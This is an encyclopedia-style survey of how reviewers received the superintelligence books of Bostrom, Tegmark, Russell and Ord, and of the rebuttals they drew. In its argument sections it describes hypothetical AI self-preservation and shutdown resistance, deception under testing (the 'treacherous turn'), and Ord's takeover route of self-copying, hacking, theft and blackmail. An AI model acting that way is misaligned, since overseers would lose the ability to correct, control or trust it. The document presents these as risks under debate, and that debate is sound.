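# Reviews and rebuttals of the superintelligence books, 2014–2020

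## The books and the argument they shared

Between 2014 and 2020 several authors argued in widely read books that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control and end human civilisation. Four books drew most of the comment: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Newspapers, philosophers, computer scientists and technologists reviewed them, often favourably and sometimes with scorn, and the authors and their defenders replied. Most of the dispute concerned a single chain of reasoning, which the four authors share in outline, though they do not all reach the same conclusion.

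### The authors and their readers

Bostrom is a philosopher who at the time directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. He later told the writer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had three aims for the book. He wanted to get people to take seriously the risk that would come with success in AI research, to break that risk into problems researchers could work on, and to give anyone setting long-term priorities a more realistic picture of the future. He wrote for an earlier version of himself, and admitted in the preface that this might prove a narrow audience. The book is accordingly dense, with formulas in the text and much of the detail in endnotes.

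Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote for the general public. *Life 3.0* opens with a short story about a team that secretly builds a self-improving machine and uses it to take over the world. Later chapters cover subjects including jobs, weapons, consciousness and the far future of the cosmos. He wanted readers to help decide what kind of future to aim for.

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, so his warning came from inside the field. In *Human Compatible* he tries to persuade his colleagues that they have defined the aim of their subject wrongly, and he proposes a better definition. He put the technical background in four appendices so that non-specialists could follow the main text.

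Ord, another Oxford philosopher, covered every large threat to humanity's future, from asteroids to engineered pandemics. He gives AI only thirteen pages in his main account of the risks, though he rates it the greatest danger.

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) was a forerunner of the four books and came out nine months before Bostrom's. Barrat drew on interviews with AI researchers and made many of the same arguments, including that advanced goal-driven systems would tend to preserve themselves and gather resources. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes how researchers try to make machine-learning systems do what people intend, and many of its cases concern systems already in use. Christian's account does not depend on superintelligence, so most of the objections to the other books do not apply to it.

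### The argument

These books use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The second part of this definition matters because, as Ord points out, people could survive a machine's seizure of power but permanently lose all control over their future.

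1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence.
2. The step from roughly human ability to something far beyond it may be fast.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. Most goals, whatever they are, favour self-preservation and the gaining of resources.
5. So a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous, and people might be unable to correct it.

Bostrom supports the opening premise by comparing people with other animals. He argues that people dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He sees no reason to treat the human level as a limit. Software has advantages over any brain because engineers can copy it and the copies can share what they learn by swapping data files. Several routes might lead to a machine more intelligent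 than people, including ordinary AI research and the detailed reproduction of a human brain in software, and the premise requires only one of them to work.

The idea of a fast step goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. As Bostrom recounts, Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design still better ones. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence.

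Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a takeoff, and distinguishes slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones of months or years and fast ones of minutes, hours or days. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable. He argues that the speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve. The effort could increase sharply once the system does most of the work of improving itself, and improvement might become easier just as the system reaches human level. He grants that a change of this size and speed has no precedent "outside myth and religion". The books' shared premise is weaker than his view, since it requires only that a fast transition be a serious possibility.

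The third premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans sensibly for his future, except that he never cares about pain that will fall on a coming Tuesday. Even if we call the man irrational, he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Critics who take "intelligence" to include qualities such as judgement or wisdom find the thesis much less plausible.

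The thesis also concerns only what is possible and, as Bostrom notes, implies nothing about how easy it would be to build a machine with any particular goal. To get from possible to likely, he adds that a simple goal, such as computing the digits of pi, is probably easier to give a machine than anything resembling human values. Ord takes the same step with the AI techniques of his day. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience which actions bring it a reward. Its designers must either write down what earns the reward or have the system infer it from watching people. Ord argues that human values are too complex to write down and that researchers cannot yet infer them fully from behaviour, so any near-term attempt would produce a flawed copy of them.

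Instrumental convergence, the fourth premise, is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: continuing to exist, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. None of them requires fear or greed. A machine that has been shut down can do little to achieve its final goal, so a machine with nearly any final goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Ord says explicitly that resistance to shutdown would follow from the pursuit of reward and not from any urge to survive. Bostrom states several conditions on the claim. An agent among rivals of similar power may find that expansion is not worthwhile, and some agents would have reason to change their own final goals, for instance so that others could trust their promises.

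### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example, the paperclip maximiser, combines these premises. It is an imagined machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In Bostrom's version, it begins as an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it becomes superintelligent, the orthogonality thesis implies that it need not adopt a worthier goal. By instrumental convergence, it has a reason to get rid of people, who might switch it off and so reduce the number of paperclips, and a further reason to use the atoms in their bodies. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, a short interview for general readers, said that most such goals are not evil in themselves and that the harm comes from the subgoals.

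Bostrom considers several more modest goals and argues that each could still go wrong. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, a machine that reasons in probabilities never becomes certain that it has made a million, so it keeps producing more. If the goal is exactly a million, it stops producing but keeps recounting, and builds ever more computers to rule out a mistake. A target anywhere between 999,000 and 1,001,000 fails in the same way. A machine designed to accept the first plan it finds with a 95 per cent chance of success might still find an all-out plan first. These arguments assume that the machine loses nothing by carrying on, and Bostrom allows that a goal with a penalty for large effects on the world might work differently. He claims that people find it far easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one.

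This leads Bostrom to the control problem, which is how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers still does what they want. Engineers could try to limit what the machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, or they could try to shape its goals. Testing it first in a closed environment would not prove it safe. A sufficiently intelligent machine would have reason to behave well under test whether its goals were good or bad, since good behaviour would get it released. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a machine with bad goals becomes strong enough to stop pretending. Because of this risk, he thinks humanity would get only one chance to solve the control problem, and would have to do so before the machine became too powerful to correct.

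A machine with reason to take control might still be unable to do so. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), which diagrams the book's reasoning as linked premises, lists that ability as a separate premise beside orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom supports it largely with the fast takeoff, in which the leading project could pull so far ahead that nobody could oppose its machine. Ord describes a more ordinary route, in which the system hides copies of itself across the internet, takes over insecure computers, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. Criminals have already done all of this, or something close to it, except the self-copying. Ord concedes that the last stage, from the power of a criminal network to power over the world, is more speculative.

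### Where the books differ

Of the four authors, Bostrom relies most on a fast takeoff. His central case is a single machine that gains an overwhelming lead and remakes the world according to its goal, and much of what makes that case frightening depends on that speed.

Russell's argument needs fewer assumptions. He criticises the approach to AI in which designers give a system a fixed, known objective and the system optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, a later statement of his position, calls this the standard model. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more capable, whether that takes a week or fifty years. He proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence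 of them. Such a machine would have a reason to accept shutdown, because a person reaching for the switch is a sign that its next action would have gone against what people want.

Tegmark lays out a dozen possible outcomes without committing to one. They include a benevolent machine dictator, an AI that keeps a few people as zoo exhibits, a surveillance state that suppresses AI research, and machines that people come to regard as their descendants. Several involve no hostile takeover. He lists them partly to bring out readers' disagreement about which they would find tolerable.

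Ord puts the danger at about one in ten over the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, notes that his main scenario is close to Bostrom's. But Ord also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful ones, and he expects some developers to pursue profit or victory in war with little regard for human values.

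### What the authors did not claim

Critics often argued against a stronger claim than the one Bostrom made. He wrote in his preface that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is near. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive within the century, but said that nobody knew. His argument concerns what would happen if such machines came, and whether preparing for them might take longer than the time available. He also warned that many of his points were probably wrong, but insisted that the usual alternative, ignoring the prospect, was worse.

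The danger the books describe does not depend on malice or robots. Bostrom attributed it to a machine's intelligence rather than a mechanical body, since a system able to manipulate people could get them to act for it. Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative", and the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. He said that the systems of 2020 posed no threat to humanity at large. He hoped AI would help against other risks, and he presented the argument as a reason to develop it cautiously, not to abandon it.

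### Which objection meets which premise

Some philosophers disputed the claim that machines can exceed human intelligence, arguing that computers have no consciousness or intentions, and so no intelligence or goals in the full sense. Others denied that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. This second objection applies equally to the intelligence explosion, which requires something whose growth produces further growth.

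Critics of the orthogonality thesis appealed to common sense, arguing that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would surely understand that nobody wants the planet turned into paperclips. Critics also called instrumental convergence anthropomorphic, meaning that it attributes human motives or feelings to something that may not have them. They argued that the will to survive and dominate comes from evolution, which machines did not go through.

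Many critics argued that the conclusion didn't deserve attention, without disputing the premises. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, includes early examples. One leading researcher compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars, meaning that superintelligence was too far off to matter. The technologist Jaron Lanier thought the subject was really religion, a view similar to the common complaint that the books are science fiction. Other critics said the authors multiplied tiny probabilities by huge numbers, or drew attention away from the harm that AI systems were already doing.

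## How newspapers and magazines received the books

Newspaper and magazine reviewers mostly called the four books speculative but still recommended them. Few examined the premises one by one. The central claim concerned a machine that nobody had built, so reviewers gave much of their attention to the prose, the authors' credentials and whether the subject was worth discussing yet.

### *Superintelligence*

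The British papers reviewed Bostrom's book in July and August 2014 and largely agreed that its subject deserved serious attention. Clive Cookson, science editor of the Financial Times, disliked the stretches of opaque language but thought Bostrom had shown a risk large enough for society to start working out how to give future machines good values. Tom Chivers of the Telegraph found the book hard but rewarding to read, and Brian Clegg, writing on a popular-science blog, thought it most resembled a textbook. In the Guardian, Caspar Henderson recalled that predictions of machines overtaking people had already failed in the 1960s, but advised against dismissing the possibility. The Economist's reviewer, under the headline "Clever cogs", saw much of the book as speculation resting on plausible conjecture, but thought the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter so much that it deserved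 hard thought even if it seemed remote.

The Guardian and The Economist both concluded, in essence, that the claim is uncertain and the stakes are high, so somebody should think about it. A reviewer can reach that conclusion without deciding whether any premise is true.

In Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Ronald Bailey agreed with Bostrom that nobody would be able to switch off a superintelligence or change its goals once it was running, but he disagreed on particulars. Bostrom had argued that connecting brains to computers would not produce superintelligence, because the brain's limited processing power would hold back the combined system. Bailey replied that the machines might do most of the processing while the brain supplied the values and goals. If that worked, it would avoid part of the control problem, although a person with such powers might also be dangerous.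 Bailey also doubted that rival states and companies would all accept Bostrom's principle of developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

Pacific Standard's review, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, was much less favorable and likened Bostrom's reasoning to arguments for the existence of God. The reviewer argued that nobody can assign probabilities to any of these futures because there is no precedent for them, and that for every future in which Bostrom's advice saves people, one can imagine another in which it kills them, perhaps because the machine punishes those who tried to restrain it. But instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some outcomes more than others, since resources help with many goals and a grudge helps with very few. The reviewer described that reasoning but considered it another grand conclusion without evidence.

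A second complaint in the same review is harder to answer. Bostrom suggested telling the machine to pursue what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. The reviewer asked how anyone would know whether the machine had estimated this correctly, since only the machine would be intelligent enough to check.

Bostrom's book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Bill Gates recommended it. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile gathered several early objections and also reported that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important. A Financial Times feature on Bostrom quoted an Oxford academic who had worked with him and would not have put runaway superintelligence among the ten greatest existential threats. The academic did not want to criticise Bostrom publicly, so published reviews may understate the doubts of people who knew him.

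### *Life 3.0*

Reviewers found Tegmark much easier to read. Dan Falk, in Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, thought some of the material was familiar from Bostrom but plenty of it was new. He noted that Science and Nature had both reviewed the book favourably. Russell wrote the Nature review, two years before his own book came out.

TimesLIVE's *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017), a reprint of the Daily Telegraph's review, praised Tegmark's clear definitions and intellectual modesty. The reviewer compared superintelligence to a massive asteroid strike, which is worth some thought even if it is very unlikely. But the reviewer doubted Tegmark's proposal that philosophers help settle which values a machine should have, because thousands of years of war and moral philosophy suggest that people do not share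 a single set.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed Tegmark's book for the Guardian, and Gulf News reprinted the review as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. Harari agreed with Tegmark that the danger lies in AI's competence, not malice, but argued that long before any superintelligence, fairly crude AI combined with biotechnology would be able to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires. Elections and markets would then lose their purpose. He called one version of this "apocalypse by shopping". He also thought Tegmark would lose many readers when he turned to the far future of the cosmos, because political systems barely manage to plan decades ahead.

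Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the Wall Street Journal, found Tegmark's book lucid but objected to its many scenarios. Because Tegmark neither defended nor refuted most of them, Rose felt that they seemed "divorced from reality". He warned readers that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea of a machine running amok. Yet he took seriously an episode that had impressed Tegmark, in which a program from the AI company DeepMind taught itself the arcade game Breakout and found a technique that none of its makers had thought of. The program later learned 49 games and beat human testers at more than half of them. Rose thought this was a very long way from general intelligence, but he allowed that a program able to teach itself games might teach itself other things.

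The most thorough attack came from the left, in Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, a long essay for the New Left Review. Impett complained that Tegmark gave more detail about the Milky Way than about machine-learning systems, and hardly considered those systems' role in global capitalism. He described the AI safety movement as largely a circle of physicists and wealthy industrialists, and denied that it had begun among worried engineers. Rose, however, reported in his review that some 1,200 people in AI, including DeepMind's founders, had endorsed a statement of principles that Tegmark helped to draft. Whether the movement's argument is sound does not depend on who started it.

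Impett's technical objection does engage with the argument. Tegmark relies on two results from the theory of computing:

- Engineers can build any logical function that a truth table describes out of copies of one simple component, the NAND gate, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on.
- Any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other computer, given unlimited time and memory.

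Tegmark concludes that computation does not depend on the material that carries it out, and so that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Impett accepts the results about computation but rejects the last step. The results show what a machine can compute, but not that it could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything, and he says many AI researchers would question whether it could. He is right that the inference has a gap, but the gap weakens Tegmark's claim about bodies more than it weakens the premise that machines can exceed human intelligence, since engineers can give a machine cameras and hands.

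### *Human Compatible*

Newspapers received Russell more warmly than the other three, at least for his main argument. Ian Sample in the Guardian found the argument convincing and called the book the year's most important on AI. Richard Waters of the Financial Times praised its rigour and dry humour. James McConnachie, in the Times, thought the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy, but considered the book significant. David Leslie, in Nature, and Melanie Mitchell, in the New York Times, wrote the hostile pieces. Both disputed whether a machine could be superintelligent and still lack common sense.

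The most detailed review was Scott Alexander's post on *Human Compatible*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in January 2020. Alexander had followed the subject for years, and Russell cites the blog in the book. Alexander valued the book partly because its existence showed that a leading computer scientist thought the risk deserved one. *Superintelligence* had already shown that someone took the risk that seriously, but Bostrom is a philosopher. Alexander also thought Russell had made the subject sound normal. Russell includes nearly all of Bostrom's strange scenarios, but he begins with existing software that pursues an easily described target instead of what people want, and then extends the problem to more capable machines.

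Alexander thought Russell's claim was much weaker than Bostrom's and therefore harder to dispute. He also improved on Russell's answer to the suggestion that engineers could keep an AI in a sealed box. Russell had replied that a clever enough machine would find ways to affect the world anyway. Alexander pointed out that Russell's own scenario has thousands of AI systems driving cars and running social media, and that nobody could box all of those up any more than they could box up the electricity supply.

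Alexander explained a benefit and a difficulty of Russell's proposed remedy, a machine that is uncertain what people want. Suppose a robot's reward is hearing its owner say "thank you". A weak robot earns the reward by doing its chores, but a powerful one might do better by threatening its owner into saying it a million times. In Russell's design, the thanks are only evidence that the robot has satisfied its owner, and thanks given under threat are not evidence of that.

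It is unclear where the robot's initial guesses should come from. Alexander retells Russell's example of a robot that has learned that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, when the person values it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that a preference might vary by day, it will not discover this however much evidence it sees. If it considers every possible preference, it can never generalise beyond what this person wanted at one minute in one room. Russell admitted that no working system solved the problem. He offered the assurance that current thinking about machine learning covers the general idea, which Alexander found half meaningless and half reassuring.

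Alexander worried most about the chapter on present misuse. He thought the press had exaggerated the dangers of faked videos, biased algorithms and online radicalisation, and that Russell leaned on those fears to make the danger from superintelligence believable. He feared that if the smaller alarms turned out to be silly, the public might ignore the more important one. Dihal (2020), reviewing the same book for Physics Today in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, admired the writing and commended Russell's treatment of current problems, but said that too many people were writing about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice was more pressing. Russell had quoted Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start work on the problem, and Dihal agreed that a few brilliant people should, with the stress on "a few".

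### *The Precipice*

Ord's book came out in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Chivers reviewed it too, in *Accidents waiting to happen* (The Spectator, 2020). He admired Ord for answering counterarguments in advance, but found some of the advice vague, since Ord urged prudence without making clear what governments should do. Bryan Appleyard of the Sunday Times had doubts about the moral philosophy but called the treatment of the science exemplary.

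In *Defending the far future*, a review for the Australian Book Review, Sparrow (2020) responded to Ord's argument that a ban on a dangerous technology would fail because a few rogue actors could flout it. Sparrow wrote that the same actors would flout regulation whenever it stood in the way of profit or national interest, which is exactly when regulation matters. If Sparrow is right, Ord's advice to proceed with caution is no more likely to work than a ban, and a reader who accepts Ord's estimate of the danger has little reason to prefer caution to a ban.

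Sparrow also feared that attention to extinction would distract from lesser disasters, especially climate change. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Book Review* praised the scholarship in Ord's book but faulted him for considering only the most extreme catastrophes and for being too confident in civilisation's ability to recover.

### Claims the reviewers could not check

Several reviewers cited surveys of researchers, and at least one misread them. Bailey wrote that about 10 per cent of AI researchers expected a machine of human-level intelligence within ten years. A commenter in an online discussion headed *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* traced this to a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, and said that half of the researchers had put the probability of an early arrival at 10 per cent. Bailey's version describes a minority who were convinced, whereas the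 survey is compatible with nobody being convinced and most researchers thinking an early arrival unlikely. Chivers cited surveys in which researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about one in twenty, to support Ord's insistence that the subject was not science fiction. That figure shows that the worry existed inside the field, but not that the researchers had a good way to estimate the chance.

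Other reviewers relied on trust in the author. Boudry (2020), in *Why you should read Toby Ord's new book on existential catastrophes*, admitted that he would probably have brushed off talk of human extinction "coming from anyone else". Sparrow observed that readers have to take many of Ord's claims on trust. It is reasonable to trust an expert on a claim you cannot check yourself, but the claim has to fall within their expertise. *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), by a machine-learning researcher, complained that people quoted Bostrom "as gospel" about machine learning although he was a philosopher. This is a stronger objection to his account of how AI might develop than to the orthogonality thesis, since philosophers do study intelligence and goals.

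Wilson (2017), reviewing *Superintelligence* for an information-science journal, objected that Bostrom tended to draw out the consequences of assumptions with little evidence behind them. Wilson suggested that casual readers might do better with a few of the reviews that summarised the argument. However, the reviewers often could not check the argument either.

### Who was hostile

Most general reviewers found the books speculative or difficult but still worth taking seriously. Pacific Standard's critic was an exception, and Rose was a milder one. Some philosophers and AI researchers wrote hostile reviews, but both professions were divided over the books.

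Among philosophers, John Searle rejected *Superintelligence*, arguing that computers have no intentions, but Singer and Parfit respected it. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was favourable, and Sparrow, despite his objections, ended by hoping that people would heed Ord's warning. In AI, *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, published in AI Magazine, dismissed the central hypothesis as unsubstantiated, but Russell, as eminent as anyone in the field, wrote one of the four books. Academics from neighbouring subjects were often friendly. Häggström (2014), a mathematical statistician, called *Superintelligence* "terribly important", and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal Futures, was favourable with reservations.

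Critical reviews had more to do with doubt about how close existing software was to general intelligence than with the reviewer's profession. Dan Gordon, who had worked in AI in the 1980s, set out that doubt most carefully in *Machine Smart*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He granted that Bostrom's argument was serious. But machine learning in 2015 meant adjusting the weights in a statistical model, and IBM's quiz-winning program Watson still needed extensive retraining for each new subject. Gordon considered three things that might close the gap: greater scale, drives of the machine's own, or something particular to brains and bodies. He argued that because nobody knew which it was, nobody could know how to control the resulting machine.

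Reviewers' fields influenced their advice more than their verdicts, and most recommended more attention to their own subject. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, thought Bostrom's basic theory deserved serious attention, and concluded that effective control would have to wait for a science of intelligence based on the study of people and their brains. Harari wanted more about politics and biotechnology, both themes of his own books. Atkinson, a bishop writing about Ord in the Church Times, contrasted the myth of progress with hope that rests on grace and redemption.

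Some of the friendliest reviewers were already part of the debate. Chivers had written a book on a similar topic before he reviewed Ord, Alexander's blog appears in Russell's index, and Russell reviewed Tegmark. Their praise is informed, but it is weaker evidence of how the argument struck people new to it.

### The reviews of a 2025 successor

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence created with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt to large-scale general AI development.

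Reviewers repeated several of the old complaints. Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that the authors had no evidence-based scientific case. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual, much as Pacific Standard's critic had compared Bostrom to a theologian. Jacob Aron of New Scientist thought the effort would be better spent on problems such as climate change. Ian Leslie, in the Observer, was not convinced that superintelligence was imminent.

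Few reviewers still complained that the book was difficult to read. Aron called it extremely readable but its argument fatally flawed, and David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found it clear but its conclusions hard to swallow. One exception was Clara Collier, who wrote in Asterisk that it was less coherent than the authors' earlier work. Reviewers objected instead to the authors' manner. Publishers Weekly noted that they presented few opposing views, and Grace Byron of the Washington Post thought the two men sounded aggrieved and tired of being ignored.

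Opinion in the general press was also more divided than before. Tom Whipple of the Times found the book's claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome, while Gareth Watkins wrote in the New Statesman that it was not a serious book. The authors' demands may explain part of this division. Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Ord mostly asked for research and caution, which a doubtful reviewer could easily accept, but a call to stop is much harder to half-agree with. Steven Levy came close to doing so in Wired. He thought the proposed remedies even less likely than the catastrophe, and his instinct was that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but he could not be sure the authors were wrong.

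## The charge that the books are science fiction

Critics meant different things when they called the books science fiction, and any one of their charges could be right even if the others were wrong. Some meant that the authors got the idea from novels and films. Some thought the scenario was too much like a film plot to be likely. Others argued that the claims are not science because nobody can test them.

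### Where the idea came from

The British computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) said in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, that science fiction had helped to motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea of superintelligence. He found Bostrom's book closer to science fiction than to engineering or philosophical analysis.

Erik Sofge had made a similar point in a 2014 Popular Science series on the myths of robotics. In *The End Is A.I.*, he pointed out that Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, was a science-fiction writer as well as a computer scientist. In *Robots Are Evil*, he traced the robot uprising to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and which he read as an allegory about class. The sceptic Michael Shermer traced the idea further back, to the old myth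 of people who play God with their technology and lose control of it.

The charge is that the idea came from stories, so there is no reason to believe it. This follows only if the stories are the only reason anyone has to believe it. For example, someone who believes that quicksand swallows people whole only because she saw it in films has no reason left once she learns that screenwriters made it up. But Bostrom gives other reasons, such as the advantages of software over brains, and a critic has to answer those even if the idea came from stories.

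The history is also less one-sided than the charge suggests. Wilks himself began by tracing the idea to two nonfiction sources, a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing and Good's 1965 paper. Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so HAL, the film's murderous computer, may be partly based on the scientists' ideas.

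Optimists about technology face the same charge. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* traces their ideas to postwar science fiction too. If an origin in fiction discredited a forecast, it would discredit forecasts of abundance as well as extinction.

In *The Myth Of AI*, an essay for the discussion website Edge, Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that technical people had rejected traditional religion and then rebuilt it in their story of superintelligence, with an end of days and a being of supreme power. He also called the story a version of the Frankenstein myth. His main concern was the harm the myth does. For example, companies presented machine translation as the work of an artificial mind and did not pay the millions of human translators whose examples it depended on. Superintelligence could still be dangerous even if this complaint is correct.

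Lanier did address the danger directly, with a thought experiment about cheap printed drones that kill people. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them out, and in the other an AI does. He thought the difference hardly mattered, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the control problem, replied in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He said this was like claiming that people rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. Lanier's example also gives both attackers the same abilities, whereas Bostrom was worried about an attacker that could outwit every attempt to stop it.

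### The resemblance to a film plot

Wilks compared Bostrom's machine with HAL, a single machine that is good at everything and has a fixed goal the crew knows nothing about. Bostrom's machine likewise hides its purpose until the treacherous turn.

The argument is that the scenario resembles a film plot, and writers choose plots because they are exciting, not because they are likely, so the scenario is unlikely. This works only if Bostrom chose his scenario as a screenwriter would. If he reached it by reasoning from premises, the resemblance is weak evidence against it. Wilks acknowledged that H. G. Wells and Jules Verne, though often wrong, were sometimes right.

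Some of Bostrom's details do resemble a screenwriter's. Edward Moore Geist, then a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, criticized one example in a review essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). In Bostrom's story, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and persuades a gullible person to mix some that it has ordered by post. It uses the result to build better and better tiny machines, until hidden factories around the world release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots at the same moment. Geist objected that this treats genius as a substitute for the long series of experiments and failures through which technology develops. This is a good objection to the story, whether or not any film has used the plot. It weakens the general argument less, because Bostrom meant the story as an illustration and a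 machine might gain power in more ordinary ways.

In an exchange over Lanier's essay, Kevin Kelly, a founder of Wired magazine, described the "usual scary scenario" in which an AI reprograms itself so that outsiders cannot alter it, and said it was unclear how this would help the AI. Muehlhauser replied that protection from outside changes would help a machine achieve almost any goal, so this was not just one scenario among many. Kelly took the self-protecting machine for a plot device, but Muehlhauser derived it from instrumental convergence. A critic who finds it far-fetched therefore has to explain what is wrong with that premise.

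Muehlhauser thought that other contributors were also answering an argument nobody had made. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that the worriers seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists did. Kelly had also written that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. Muehlhauser cited the trading programs that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital. They show that software can do expensive harm faster than people can react, but they had nothing like the general abilities of the machine Bostrom described.

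The best-known official version of the comparison with films came from a panel of AI researchers at Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) says that, unlike in the movies, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or ...". The panel had studied life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which gave it grounds to judge the near future but not what is possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a panel member, has written elsewhere that human-level AI is of course possible in principle, though much further away than many people say. Russell attacked the remark in *Human Compatible*. The remark also fails to address the books' argument, which does not depend on robots.

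### The Terminator pictures

The authors blamed the press for much of the resemblance. Russell recounts in his book, and Dihal repeats in her review, that someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked him when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had an article online with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

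Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, made the same complaint. Its *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical article, illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, as a neat summary of what AI researchers do *not* worry about. Such articles suggest that machines will become conscious, turn evil and attack in robot bodies, none of which is part of the argument. Katja Grace (2017), who studies forecasts about AI, distinguished her concerns from those of the crowd who "put pictures of Terminator on everything". Some sceptics sympathised. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the institute's 2015 letter on AI safety remarkably even-handed and blamed journalists for turning it into a scare. When the website Transcend Media Service reposted Geist's essay, it added a Terminator picture, even though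 the essay dismissed superintelligence.

But the authors also used science fiction. Russell and Tegmark were two of the four signatories of *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), a newspaper article that appeared two months before *Superintelligence*. It began with a new Johnny Depp film and warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as mere science fiction. Sofge pointed to that opening and said Hawking had written about the subject only because of the film. Tegmark began his own book with a short story. Wilks noticed that Bostrom, after assuring readers that a superintelligence would not want to carry off girls in flimsy dresses, printed several pictures of monsters doing so, though Bostrom was making fun of the mistake.

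Picture editors are therefore to blame for the guns and the red eyes, but Wilks found the single all-powerful machine with a hidden purpose in Bostrom's text.

### Whether anyone can test the claims

Sofge thought it pointless to argue with Hawking, because nobody can disprove someone else's version of the future. In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called the subject string theory for programmers, meaning that it was fun to think about but could not be tested by experiment. On this view, the claims are not science because nobody can test them, and so nobody needs to act on them.

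The last step is doubtful. Nobody has tested what a full-scale nuclear war would do, and governments still try hard to avoid one. The argument also requires that nobody could ever test the claims, which is much more than saying that nobody had done so by 2014.

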